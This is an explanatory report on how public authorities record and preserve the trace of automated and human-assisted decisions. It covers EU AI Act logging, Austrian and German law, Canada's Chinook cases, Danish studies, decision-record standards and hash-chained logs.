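The EU's AI Act adds logging duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider (the company or body that develops the system or has it developed) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, here the authority using the system, for the logs it controls. EU or national law can require a longer period.

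These duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU package that amended the Act, postponed them for the systems listed in Annex III. Cornelißen gives 2 December 2027 as the new date. An authority that buys a system now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so the logging requirements belong in the contract.

Many public decisions will remain outside the list. The table applies Annex III to some typical cases. Its second column gives the normal result, but the result for a particular system depends on its intended purpose.

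| Use of software | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI assesses whether someone qualifies for a benefit, or whether to cut it | Yes, if the benefit counts as essential public assistance | Annex III, point 5 |
| AI assesses applications for asylum, visas or residence permits | Yes | Annex III, point 7 |
| AI helps to assess ordinary income tax | Usually not | Tax assessment is not on the list |
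| AI checks an application for a building permit or trade licence | Usually not | These permits are not on the list |
| A fixed formula calculates the housing benefit | No | People wrote all the rules, so it is normally not an AI system at all |

Article 6(3) also excludes some systems within the listed fields, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. A tool that sorts incoming letters by subject could qualify. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, such as a tool that estimates from personal data who is likely to have undeclared income.

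Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs to record events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. It does not require the legal basis of a decision, the recipient's arguments or the reasons for rejecting them, so even a fully compliant log would not be a case file. The article requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A benefits system's log could therefore comply fully and show neither A nor B.

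The log may also be gone before a court needs it. Suppose an AI system recommends the cut in March and a court hears the case in November. The authority could lawfully have deleted the log by then, because the minimum retention period is six months, unless the rules on case files required it to keep the relevant entries longer. The provider may also hold the log, under a session number instead of the case number. For the log to be useful as evidence, someone has to select the entries that belong to the case and connect them to the file while they still exist.

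### What the authority must tell the person

An Austrian automated notice must state that it is fully automated. It must also include the authority's name, the date, the authority's official electronic signature and the usual instructions on remedies. The date is when the system stops changing the text.

The authority must list on its website the matters that it decides automatically and explain, as Article 13 GDPR requires, the logic involved and the consequences for the person. It may automate only procedures that begin after it publishes this information. In its notes, the Bundeskanzleramt also says that a plain-language summary should accompany every automated decision, but section 18a of the bill does not require one.

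The consequence depends on which rule the authority breaks. Without the official signature, no decision exists. If the authority skipped the test phase or the publication, the notice exists but is unlawful, and it becomes final unless the recipient objects in time.

German law gives the recipient less, because Section 39(2) VwVfG lets an authority omit the reasons when it issues a decision with the help of automatic equipment and the circumstances of the case do not call for them. But Section 24(1) requires an authority that uses such equipment to take account of relevant facts the person has stated, even if the automatic procedure would not pick them up. That protects a recipient who writes about the bonus, though someone who is told only "410 euros" has no prompt to write.

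Data protection law can fill part of this gap throughout the EU. Under Article 15 GDPR, a person may ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the customer failed an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. If the agency invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

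The Court mentioned that one sufficient explanation could be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the housing benefit, the authority could do this in one line, such as "We counted 2,200 euros from the tax register; with 1,700 euros you would receive 560." That line would probably lead the recipient straight to the bonus, but the authority can write it only if it kept the value that the system used in March.

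Article 15 guarantees this information for automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so a decision that B really examined may fall outside it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, even when a human made the decision based on the system's output. This right covers most of the systems in Annex III and no others, and it applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 also requires the authority to tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, so an authority should check its starting date separately.

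Before making a decision, Canadian departments must give notice that automation will play a part in it, and afterwards they must provide a meaningful explanation. The required detail increases with the impact level.

### How the person gets a human decision

In Austria, a person who wants a human to decide must file an objection (*Vorstellung*) within two weeks under section 57b. The objection must be in writing and identify the contested decision, but it needs no reasons. The decision then lapses retroactively, whether or not it was lawful, and an official must approve any new one. The person can challenge the new decision in the administrative court. If the authority started the procedure without an application because it already had all the data, section 57a(2) provides the same remedy. Automated penal orders, such as speeding fines, keep their existing remedies.

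The Bundeskanzleramt designed the objection to satisfy Article 22 GDPR. An ordinary complaint to the court would have been a weaker safeguard because the person would have had to argue that the decision was unlawful, and the authority could have passed the complaint on without reconsidering the case.

Section 68(2a) lets the authority revoke or change an automated decision within two months, but the person affected cannot use it to demand a review. The notes call it an emergency brake for suspected errors in a large batch of notices. The authority needs no specific ground and may change the decision to the person's disadvantage, though it must preserve acquired rights as far as possible.

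If the recipient gets the notice on 3 March, the objection period ends on 17 March. According to the notes, the authority may not use section 68(2a) until that period is over, and it may then do so from 18 March to 3 May. If the recipient discovers the bonus in June, both periods have ended. The authority can still correct the amount in the recipient's favour under the older section 68(2), but the recipient has no right to make it do so.

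The ministerial draft in the files of the Nationalrat differed on this point. One version gave the authority six months, but only for unlawful decisions, while the other gave it three months without that condition. The draft also let people refuse automation in advance. Applicants could do so in the application, and others could do so within a week of learning about the procedure. The bill dropped this right. According to epicenter.works, the change shifts the risk to the affected person, who has two weeks to spot an error that may look entirely plausible, while the authority has longer to correct its own errors.

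The complaint about the time limit seems stronger than the one about advance refusal. A person who suspects a mistake can remove the decision with a short letter, which is more than most remedies achieve, but neither right helps much if the person suspects nothing. A human might also have missed the bonus, as A and B both did in the original example.

### Whose name the decision carries

An Austrian automated decision carries no official's name because no official approved it. Ordinary decisions with an electronic signature need not carry a name either, so the label "fully automated" may be the only sign the recipient sees of whether anyone looked at the case.

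Under section 37(5) VwVfG, a German authority may omit both signature and name from a written decision that it issues with the help of automatic equipment. This covers far more than fully automated decisions. If one official checks the income, another approves the result and the system prints the letter, the notice can look exactly like one that nobody saw. A missing name is therefore no evidence of who decided, and only the file can show it.

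A record could still name the people behind each automated notice. Under the Austrian notes, an official such as the head of the authority approves a rule-based system before it goes into use, but the bill does not require the individual file to identify that official or mention the approval. Werner Gradwohl of the opposition FPÖ raised concerns about traceability and responsibility in the Federal Council, according to APA-OTS. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, had already demanded that final responsibility rest with a human. Article 26 of the AI Act will require authorities to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but it does not require the decision or its file to name them.

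Finland has gone furthest in linking automation to responsible officials. Its constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and legislators wanted to keep that accountability when no official handles the case. The deployment decision must therefore state who is responsible for the automated process. If the housing-benefit office were Finnish, a reader who found no A or B in the file could learn from that decision who was answerable for using the register's figure unchanged.

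## Where the trace of a decision gets lost

The housing-benefit office's files can fail to show who accepted 2,200 euros as regular income even if the office has clear legal duties, a modern e-file system and honest officials. The usual causes are everyday habits and system settings. To find them in a particular office, an auditor or manager can take one closed case, ask the people who handled it what happened, and check whether each step is in the file.

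### Steps that never reach the file

Suppose caseworker A asks team leader B in a chat whether the register's income figure can be right, and B replies "yes, leave it". B has now decided to accept the figure, and the approval half an hour later only confirms that decision. If neither of them saves the chat, the file contains a draft and an approval, and it looks as if nobody questioned the figure. Emails and meetings can leave the same gap. Possible signs of one are a draft that changes between two versions with no note to explain why, or a notice that mentions a fact found nowhere else in the file.

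In their audits, the Rechnungshöfe des Bundes und der Länder found that German authorities often keep relevant records outside the official file, for example in officials' private working files, network drives, email systems, SharePoint and IT support ticket systems. The auditors give no figures, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

The trace of a decision gets lost partly because filing takes effort. *Ein Blick in die Praxis* (Löbel, Schuppan and Dozenko 2018) reports a December 2017 survey of staff in 96 German jobcentres that had introduced e-files, with 2,661 complete responses. Almost three quarters of respondents thought they could file cases as correctly as on paper. But about one in ten complained that the e-file took more time, and one wrote that choosing the right document type, category and label took a great deal of effort. An official with a full work queue has little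 reason to go through those steps for a short chat message.

The survey also suggests that emails and short phone calls were replacing corridor conversations. This could help traceability because an email, unlike a corridor conversation, leaves a written trace, but it helps a later reader only if someone moves the email into the file.

Outside inspectors may not find these gaps either. *Canada Border Services Agency (Re)* (2026), by Canada's Office of the Information Commissioner, reports on the alleged destruction of records about ArriveCAN, a pandemic border app. It explains that the investigation did not examine whether officials should have created particular records, because the Access to Information Act covers only records that exist when someone requests them. An inquiry with that limit can find a deleted email but can't criticise an authority for failing to minute a meeting.

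### One case in several places

When the record of a case is split between a specialist system and an e-file, a colleague from another department may open only one of them. A simple test is to ask a clerk to produce the whole case from the e-file system alone and to note each time the clerk has to open another program.

Part of the trace may also be on paper. According to the Rechnungshöfe des Bundes und der Länder, authorities often run paper and electronic files side by side while switching to electronic files, and auditors have found that neither is then complete. The audit offices accept parallel files only for a transition period, during which it must always be clear which file is the official one. They also warn against losing information, including colour, when officials scan paper. In offices where pen colour shows who wrote a remark, a black-and-white scan no longer identifies the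 author.

Staff may also return to paper after the changeover. The jobcentre software let them open no more than five documents at once and showed no page numbers. Löbel and colleagues found that some employees therefore printed parts of the e-file, especially when they had to work in several applications at once. If B writes "bonus?" on such a printout and throws it away, the only record of doubt about the income is lost.

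Sometimes only the affected person can prove that something is missing from a case file. In February 2026, a judge of Canada's Federal Court noticed that applicants from Fiji appeared to have submitted documents that were not in the certified record of their case. The judge told both sides to be ready to discuss this at the hearing. The gap was visible because the record could be compared with the applicants' own documents. Missing internal notes can't be detected this way, because nobody outside the authority has a copy of them.

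The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how hard it is to put scattered files back together. The tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their benefits, often in full. Parents needed their personal files to show what they had sent in and why the authority had rejected it, but some files that reached parents and courts were incomplete. In December 2019, some parents received copies in which officials had blacked out large parts. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The recovery organisation, Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen, has since had to collect each family's documents from several systems, and many parents have waited a long time for the result.

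A parent can hardly tell whether officials withheld a missing page, never filed it or could not find it. The difference matters because the authority can still release a withheld page. A file assembled years later contains only what the search found, so a missing payslip is weak evidence that the parent never sent one.

### Entries that prove less than they seem to

If a specialist system keeps only current values, a later correction overwrites the figure a decision was based on. An auditor can look for this by recalculating some old notices from the current values. A mismatch suggests either that a value was overwritten or that the original calculation was wrong, and the auditor can't tell which without a history of the field. There is little evidence on how often values are lost this way, partly because an overwritten value leaves no record.

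Account names can mislead in a similar way. An event log may show that an account called "Team 3" or "team leader" approved a notice, but several people may know the password. If B goes on holiday and colleague C approves notices with B's login, the wrong person's name appears in the log. Approvals on days when the account holder was on leave are a good sign of this. Staff in the jobcentre survey praised broad access rights because they made it easy to stand in for a sick colleague. With such rights, the log still shows who approved what if all officials use their own logins, but the survey doesn't show whether they did.

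The register's report may be one or two clicks away from the notice, so B's click on "approve" doesn't show whether B opened the report. The timing of several approvals can give a hint about how carefully B read, but timing alone can't prove it. If B approved 40 notices in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each, careful reading in that time is unlikely, but B might have read them all earlier that morning.

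Standard text can hide the reasons for a decision. For example, the benefits system might let A insert the sentence "Your income was determined on the basis of the available evidence" with one click. That sentence is true of nearly every case, so it does not explain any particular decision. If a paragraph would fit equally well in another recipient's notice, it does not show why the authority decided this case as it did.

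Still, standard text has some advantages. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) examined automated decisions in four areas of Danish policy and found that prepared text helped authorities include everything the law formally requires and, to some extent, made notices easier to understand. The risk is that an official chooses a paragraph without checking that it fits.

### Records that disappear or become unreadable

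When an authority moves to a new system, it may transfer the documents and the current field values but leave behind old versions, links and logs. It may also transfer account numbers without the list that connects them to names. If hundreds of old documents have the same creation date, or "migration" as their author, the original metadata was probably lost in the move.

Lawful deletion can also remove part of the trace, for example when the retention period for a log ends years before that for the notice. The Rechnungshöfe des Bundes und der Länder therefore require rules on when officials may delete or change material in a file and who may order it. They also require the file to record each deletion or change in a tamper-proof way. Without such a record, a reader can't tell whether a gap comes from routine deletion or concealment.

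Some logs survive but are of little use to the people who need them. A line such as "U0417 ST 30>40" may mean that B approved the notice, but only a technician with the right code table will know that. An auditor can test for this by asking the caseworker to explain five lines from a closed case. The German audit offices insist on receiving log data in a form they can read and process, if necessary with special viewing software. This demand does not show how many authorities fail to meet it.

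### Chinook and the deleted working notes

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) provides a well-documented example of deletion by design. It uses Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook takes data from the department's official case system, the Global Case Management System (GCMS), and arranges them so that officers do not have to click through many screens. IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that the tool started as a pilot in 2018, contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. A sample study in December 2020 found that it made processing 18–30% more efficient.

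Officers can also write working notes in Chinook. A user manual compares them to a "post-it note" that marks a special action an application needs. Officers did not have to keep these notes. The department told them to delete some of the tool's records every day, according to court documents reported in The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*. Using Chinook was optional, and the department's witness, Andie Daponte, could not confirm how many officers used it or which version they used.

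According to openparliament.ca, the MP Jenny Kwan asked in a parliamentary committee whether the department kept or deleted the working notes. The department said, according to the same source, that officers' determinations and rationale are stored in GCMS and that it deletes neither. In its briefing, IRCC defended the design on privacy grounds, since a tool that stores nothing does not create another database of personal information.

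Even if all of this is true, the record can still have a gap. GCMS contains the officer's final reasons, but the working notes might have shown what the officer looked at or doubted before reaching them. Privacy is a good reason to delete copies of client data that GCMS already holds, but a weaker reason to delete the working notes, because no other copy of them exists.

IRCC wanted a court to settle whether its records were complete without the Chinook material, and chose *Ocran v Canada* (2022 FC 175) as a test case. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, writes that IRCC hoped for judicial approval of Chinook and never got it. The Federal Court dismissed the student's application in February 2022 but, according to IRCC, did not rule on whether the record was complete, because the two sides were not directly in dispute about it.

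In 2023 the Court decided several cases in which applicants blamed the tool more directly. Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that general objections failed. In *Haghshenas*, the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. In *Raja*, the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. Applicants did better when they attacked the reasons given for a refusal. In *Safarian*, the notes were mostly standard text that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge did not object to standard text as such, but found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan, though the judge did not find that Chinook was necessarily to blame.

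The Federal Court (2024) dealt with the deleted material itself in *Mehrara v Canada* (2024 FC 1554). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business, wanted to study management in Canada. The officer refused the permit, partly because the plan did not seem a logical step in Mehrara's career. Mehrara and her son argued that the court record was incomplete because it lacked three things from Chinook:

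- the officer's working notes,
- any risk indicators, which warn officers of patterns that the department associates with problems such as fraud, and
- the spreadsheet that brought the information together.

They had not asked for an order to produce the material, because there was nothing left to produce.

Justice Battista held that the record was complete for this case. A document is relevant if it bears on the error the applicant alleges, and the main complaint was that the officer's reasons did not match the evidence. The Court could check that by comparing the two. The Court regarded working notes as passing thoughts that the final reasons replace, and warned that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine every such thought. The risk indicator field in GCMS contained "N/A", and GCMS also held everything in the spreadsheet except the working notes.

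Mehrara still won, because the study plan explained in detail how the degree would help with the business and the officer had not said why this was unconvincing. The Court also warned that the record might be incomplete in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators, so the systematic daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

The ruling works well for applicants who receive poor reasons, because they can win without the notes, but it offers less to someone whose refusal is well written. Suppose an officer noted "bank letter not opened" and later inserted a standard paragraph saying that the bank letter was insufficient. The note would prove a serious error. But the applicant can't allege that error without seeing the note, and the Court treats the note as relevant only if it is connected to the error alleged. The Court also kept the usual presumption that an officer has considered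 all the evidence. The applicants tried to estimate how little time the officer had for their case, but the department disputed the figures and the judge called the assumptions behind them untested. A log of the officer's work might have settled that dispute.

*Mehrara* was still the latest Chinook ruling that Karas and Asadi discussed in July 2026. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024) announced additional oversight of Chinook, including Algorithmic Impact Assessment. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) describes a newer practice of sending the officer's decision notes with the refusal letter. This lets applicants see the reasons without requesting them, but the notes only explain the decision, and the change does not bring back working notes.

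The final notes have to explain the decision on their own, because lawyers can't add missing reasoning afterwards. In *Bista v Canada* (2026 FC 128), another study-permit case, the Federal Court did not let the minister's counsel fill obvious gaps in an officer's reasoning (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court remits case*).

### How automated decisions lose their trace in Denmark

With Chinook, an officer still handled each case. Roehl and Crompvoets studied four policy areas, and in three of them (illness benefits, agricultural subsidies and property valuation for tax) software made 70–80% of the decisions without any official. In the fourth, which helps people return to work after a long illness, the system suggested steps and officials handled every case.

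The researchers collected their material in three municipalities and three national agencies between October 2019 and December 2020. They interviewed managers, specialists and caseworkers in 60 interviews, read 159 documents, and made 13 observations, some by following a caseworker for a whole day. They sorted the material into themes and compared the four areas.

Data can change before they reach the authority that uses them. Entitlement to illness benefit reimbursements depends partly on salary, and the Danish tax authorities automatically supply the salary data, with codes for the type of pay. They sometimes adjust these codes without clear warning, so the benefits system may receive missing or wrong figures and issue a wrong decision in the municipality's name. The municipality's file might record every step correctly and still not show that the tax authorities' change caused the error.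 Even a complete history of field values would not help much unless someone had also kept the old meaning of each code.

The study also found that nobody had clearly written down who was responsible for checking the automated decisions. Many managers thought this was the IT unit's job, and the researchers found no official document that divided the task between units. One head of department wondered whether managers had to oversee such decisions at all. The systems gave managers plenty of figures on how many cases their staff had processed, but none on whether the decisions were right.

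Too much information can obscure the reason for a decision, just as too little can. Farmers often received notices with 10–15 pages of detailed text and maps, which the researchers thought most farmers could not understand. The property valuation used more than 100 data points per property, but its notices highlighted the main differences from 15 nearby properties and referred owners to a website for the rest. According to a head of department, a more aggressive machine-learning method would have given better results, but the agency rejected it in favour of a simpler method that it could explain.

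Officials also did things the automated trace did not capture. One caseworker often told vulnerable people in advance what the system's "cold" letters would mean, but said colleagues did not really discuss this with their manager. Someone who later reads only the letters will not know that the caseworker explained them.

The researchers chose the four areas for their differences and approached the authorities through the first author's personal contacts, so the areas are not a representative sample. Two of the systems were also still being introduced. The study therefore shows how a trace can get lost, but not how often this happens.

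The case study is one of five linked studies in the first author's doctoral thesis, *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2022). Another draws on interviews with 43 Danish policy makers and practitioners. Røhl, who was employed by the publicly owned IT company KOMBIT during the research, concludes that officials are too little aware of how automation affects good administration, and that the benefits seldom come about by themselves, whereas harm tends to.

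### Would structured data close the gaps?

Several of these problems arise because officials work with data but keep documents. Herzberg regards keeping documents as a nineteenth-century habit. Replacing them with database entries would remove the mismatch. Simple procedures would then run in a workflow system and complicated ones in a specialist system, and the e-file would become an archive for the remaining documents. Herzberg accepts that authorities need e-files during the transition, but doubts that they should spend so much money and attention on them.

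The proposal has an advantage in the housing-benefit case. If the tax register supplied regular pay and one-off payments in separate fields, the benefits system could automatically leave out the 500-euro bonus, and the record would show that it had done so. A scanned payslip contains the same information, but the system can't use it until someone reads it.

Conversations are harder to deal with. Herzberg proposes leaving chats, emails and project work in separate tools and storing them, or their results, when they are relevant to the case. Officials already face the same choice with an e-file, and they would probably make the same omissions. The table applies the proposal to each cause.

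| Cause | Likely effect of replacing documents with data |
|---|---|
| Email, chat and meetings | Little change, since someone must still record the outcome |
| Specialist system and e-file each hold half | Mostly solved if all the work takes place in one system |
| Overwritten fields | Worse, unless the system keeps every earlier value |
| Shared or substitute accounts | No change |
| Approval by click | No change, since the entry still doesn't show what the official read |
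| Standard text | Possibly worse, if officials choose reasons from a list of codes |
| Mixed paper and electronic files | Solved for new cases that arrive through web forms |
| Migration and deletion | Greater risk, because data also need their field definitions and code tables |
| Logs that only technicians can read | More serious, because fewer documents remain to explain the steps |

Structured data would thus fix the split between systems and much of the trouble with paper, but the trace would depend more on histories, definitions and readable logs. The Danish authorities already work largely with structured data, and the salary codes show how this can go wrong. If the tax office moved bonuses into the code for regular pay, the housing-benefit system would count them again, even though every field in the recipient's record would look correct.

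## Recording human steps so that later changes show

A judge can't tell from the log entry "B approved the notice, 10:40" who decided that 2,200 euros was the recipient's regular income. The housing-benefit office therefore has to record each human step when someone takes it, in enough detail to distinguish caseworker A's judgement from team leader B's approval. It also has to protect the record, because an official who fears blame has a motive to change it later to look better.

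### What to write down at each step

Eight fields are enough to record most human steps. The table shows them for the housing-benefit case, with invented entries for the morning of 2 March.

| Field | Question it answers | Income accepted | Notice drafted | Notice approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Who acted? | A | A | B |
| Role and source of authority | In what function, and with what power? | Caseworker, under the office's allocation of duties | Caseworker, under the office's allocation of duties | Team leader, under the signing rules of 1 January |
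| Time | When? | 10:09 | 10:24 | 10:40 |
| Action | What kind of step was it? | Decided a question of fact | Wrote a draft | Gave final sign-off |
| Document version | Which text did it concern? | Calculation sheet, version 1 | Notice, version 1 | Notice, version 1 |
| Material in view | What could the person have known? | Register's report | Register's report, calculation sheet | Notice only; register's report not opened |
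| Reason | Why? | "Register shows 2,200; no sign of one-off pay" | "620 − 30% of 700 = 410" | "Calculation correct" |
| Substitution or co-signature | For whom, or with whom? | None | None | None |

A judge who reads this in September can see that A made the judgement about regular income and that B checked the arithmetic without opening the register's report. The benefit is still wrong, but the judge knows who made the mistake and what that person was thinking.

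Officials don't have to type most of this. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive measures, where a system records events automatically, from active ones, where a person has to enter something. The e-file system can fill in the person, time and version by itself, as long as every official has a separate login. It can take the role from a list of signing powers. If B's superior granted the power orally, someone should record in that list who granted it and when.

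When an official records a step afterwards, the record should show both when the step happened and when the official wrote it down, such as 10:15 for A's call to the employer and 16:00 for the note about it. A note written in September about a call in March may be accurate, but a reader has good reason to trust it less.

To record what material the official had in view, the system can list which documents the official opened and in which version. The field's label shouldn't imply that the official also read them.

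The last field matters most during holidays. If colleague C approves the notice in B's absence, the record should name C as the person who approved it and B as the official C stood in for, and cite the rule that allowed the substitution. For a co-signature, the record should state which part the co-signer took responsibility for, because a legal adviser who checked the wording on remedies has not vouched for the income figure.

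Only a person can fill in the "reason" field. Australian law offers a useful model for it. Brandes reports that where a statute there requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. "Income is regular, because the register shows the same amount for the past six months" would meet that standard, and A could not have written it without looking at those months.

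### Ten questions for a decision record

Even when all eight fields are filled in, a stranger may still be unable to use the record. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, November 2026) starts from four things such a reader must be able to do: explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, derive it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The paper proposes ten questions for a record to answer. To show that each is needed, Brandes leaves it unanswered, answers the other nine and checks whether any of the four uses fails. The table applies the questions, slightly reworded, to the housing-benefit case and compares them with the event records above.

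| Question | Answer in the housing-benefit case | Do the event records answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who was it? | A: the regular income is 2,200 euros | Yes |
| Why was this not already settled? | The register doesn't separate regular pay from bonuses | No |
| On what material did they decide? | The register's report | Yes |
| Who or what decided? | A accepted the figure, B approved the notice | Yes |
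| Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | 620 euros minus 30% of income above 1,500 | Partly; the calculation is there, the legal basis is not |
| What resulted, where and for how long? | 410 euros a month until the next reassessment | Partly; the amount is there, the period is not |
| What does the decision not establish? | That the recipient earns 2,200 euros every month | No |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The income and the formula stay the same | No |
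| Can someone derive it again, and what can't they repeat? | The calculation can be repeated, A's judgement can't | No |
| On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | With a payslip, by an objection to the authority | No |

Instructions for challenging the decision belong in the notice anyway, and A could fill the other gaps with a note of a few lines. The second question is the most valuable because, to answer it, A would have had to notice that the register's figure might include a bonus, and might then have asked for a payslip.

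Such a note takes time, so an office shouldn't demand it for every step. Brandes sensibly accepts a normal entry in the event log where a step settled no open question. A change of address needs only the automatic fields, while a decision on whether a payment is regular income needs the full record. The weakness of this rule is that it relies on the official to notice an open question, and A apparently didn't.

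Brandes also separates four properties that people easily confuse. Conformance is what a machine can check, for example that no field is empty and that the approval isn't dated before the draft. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough for the four uses, which a reader has to judge. B's "calculation correct" conforms and is just about adequate, because the reader can see what B checked. "Approved after examination" would also conform, but the reader would learn nothing from it. Fidelity means that the record is true. If it lists the register's report as the basis, for example, A must really have used that report. Merits concern whether the decision was right.

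Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and true, even if the decision it records is wrong. This suits case files, since the people who most need one are usually looking for a mistake. Brandes doesn't claim that a sufficient record meets any legal duty, and concedes that the ten questions were developed with Brandes's own record format in mind.

To test how many defects software can catch, Brandes wrote three synthetic records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change in a clinical-trial registry, and derived 164 variants with one defect each. The format's built-in check, which compares a record with a formal description of its structure, rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. Of these, 60 had a blank answer, 23 lacked a field needed for that type of case, and 30 had two entries that were inconsistent with each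 other. Three further checks were bound to catch all 113, and did, because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects. The share of defects caught is therefore not evidence of how the checks would perform on real files.

Two records built to show the limits are more informative. The built-in check accepted the first even though every field that should answer the ten questions was blank. In the second, Brandes rewrote a split vote as a unanimous one. That record passed all four checks, and a reader would have found nothing wrong with it either. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker did not write could have revealed the change.

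Brandes also looked at 25 real statements of reasons, one from each of 25 online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and they submit a version to a public database. All 25 identified who had decided and what the restriction was. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

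The sample contains only 25 statements from a database of more than 4.7 billion, and 23 of them come from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder was involved. Platforms that remove posts also work differently from a benefits office. The sample can't show how common empty reasons are in public authorities, but it does show that a mandatory field can be filled in without answering the question, as Brandes points out.

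### Connecting the steps

Event records from different systems are hard to combine if each system uses its own terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common model for such records, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). *PROV-DM* describes the history of any object with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a figure. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

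In the housing-benefit case, the register's report, the draft and the approved notice are entities. Drafting is an activity that used the report and generated the draft, with A as its agent. Approval is an activity that used the draft and generated the approved notice, with B as its agent. A reader can follow these links back from the approved notice through B's approval, the draft and A's drafting to the 2,200 euros recorded in the report. The links also work if the report is in the specialist system and the notice is in the e-file system, provided that both systems can export their data in this form.

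The model also records substitution, using a relation called delegation: one agent acts on behalf of another, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome. If C approves the notice for B, the record links C to both the approval and B. The model does not specify how much responsibility B keeps, which depends on the office's rules.

A more unusual element is the plan, the set of steps an agent meant to follow. Plans are entities, so they can have their own history. The office could record the benefit system's specification as the plan for A's calculation, along with which officials wrote and approved that specification. A reader of the individual file could then identify the people who decided that the system should use the register's figure unchanged.

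The model can mislead in two ways. It allows software to be an agent, so a diagram may show the benefit system in the same position as B, although nobody can call software to account. Also, a record that something was used does not show that it had any influence. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. If B opened the register's report, the record may show that the approval used it, even if B closed it without reading the income line. The core model also has no term for a reason or a legal power, so an authority would have to add both as extensions.

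### Who may delete or change something

Under the 2011 guidance of the Arbeitsgruppe „Elektronische Verwaltungsakte“ for the German administrative courts, the system should prevent later changes to a file, even by officials authorised to keep it. The exceptions are cases where officials have good grounds for a change, such as when a letter about another recipient has been misfiled or data protection law requires a correction.

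The authority needs written rules for the exceptions, covering the permitted grounds, the time limits and who may order a change at which stage. Every deletion or change must leave an entry in the file stating what was deleted or changed, how much, why, when, who ordered it and who carried it out.

The guidance names the person who orders a deletion separately from the person who carries it out because they may be different people. Each authority has to decide when to separate the power to order a deletion from the technical permission to carry it out, and build that decision into its software. The working group suggests that the rules may depend on the occasion, on how long the document has been in the file and on how far the case has progressed, with stricter conditions later, such as the involvement of a second person. For example, the housing-benefit office might let A move a misfiled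 letter on the day it arrives. Once the recipient has objected, B would have to order the removal and the records office would carry it out. The rules must always prevent officials from quietly reworking a file before it goes to court.

Removed items go into a bin inside the file, separate from the other documents and with special access rights if necessary. Suppose the recipient's payslip arrives in April, and A removes it as "misfiled". The entry records that A removed it, and the payslip stays in the bin, so a reviewer can check whether it belonged to someone else. Keeping documents in a bin is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to erase data, because they still exist. Where such a duty applies, the authority would probably have to delete the document and keep only the entry about the deletion, worded so that it doesn't repeat the erased data.

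The guidance requires protection against attacks from inside the authority as well as from outside. Access rights provide only part of this protection, because a database administrator may be able to alter the file and the log without using the e-file system.

### Making alterations visible

Cryptography can make the administrator's alteration detectable, though it can't prevent it. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a secure function, nobody can in practice find different data with the same hash.

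In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry covers the entry and the previous hash. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the three steps from 2 March and H is the hash function, then

h₁ = H(E₁), h₂ = H(E₂, h₁) and h₃ = H(E₃, h₂).

If someone later changes A's reason in E₁ to "payslip checked", h₁ changes, and therefore so do h₂ and h₃. Anyone who kept the old h₃ will notice the difference.

Someone outside the office has to keep the latest hash, because an administrator who controls the whole log can change E₁ and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will be consistent. For example, the office could send the latest hash to the audit office every night. This would expose any later change to entries made up to that point, but not a change someone made to an entry in the afternoon, before the first hash covering it went out.

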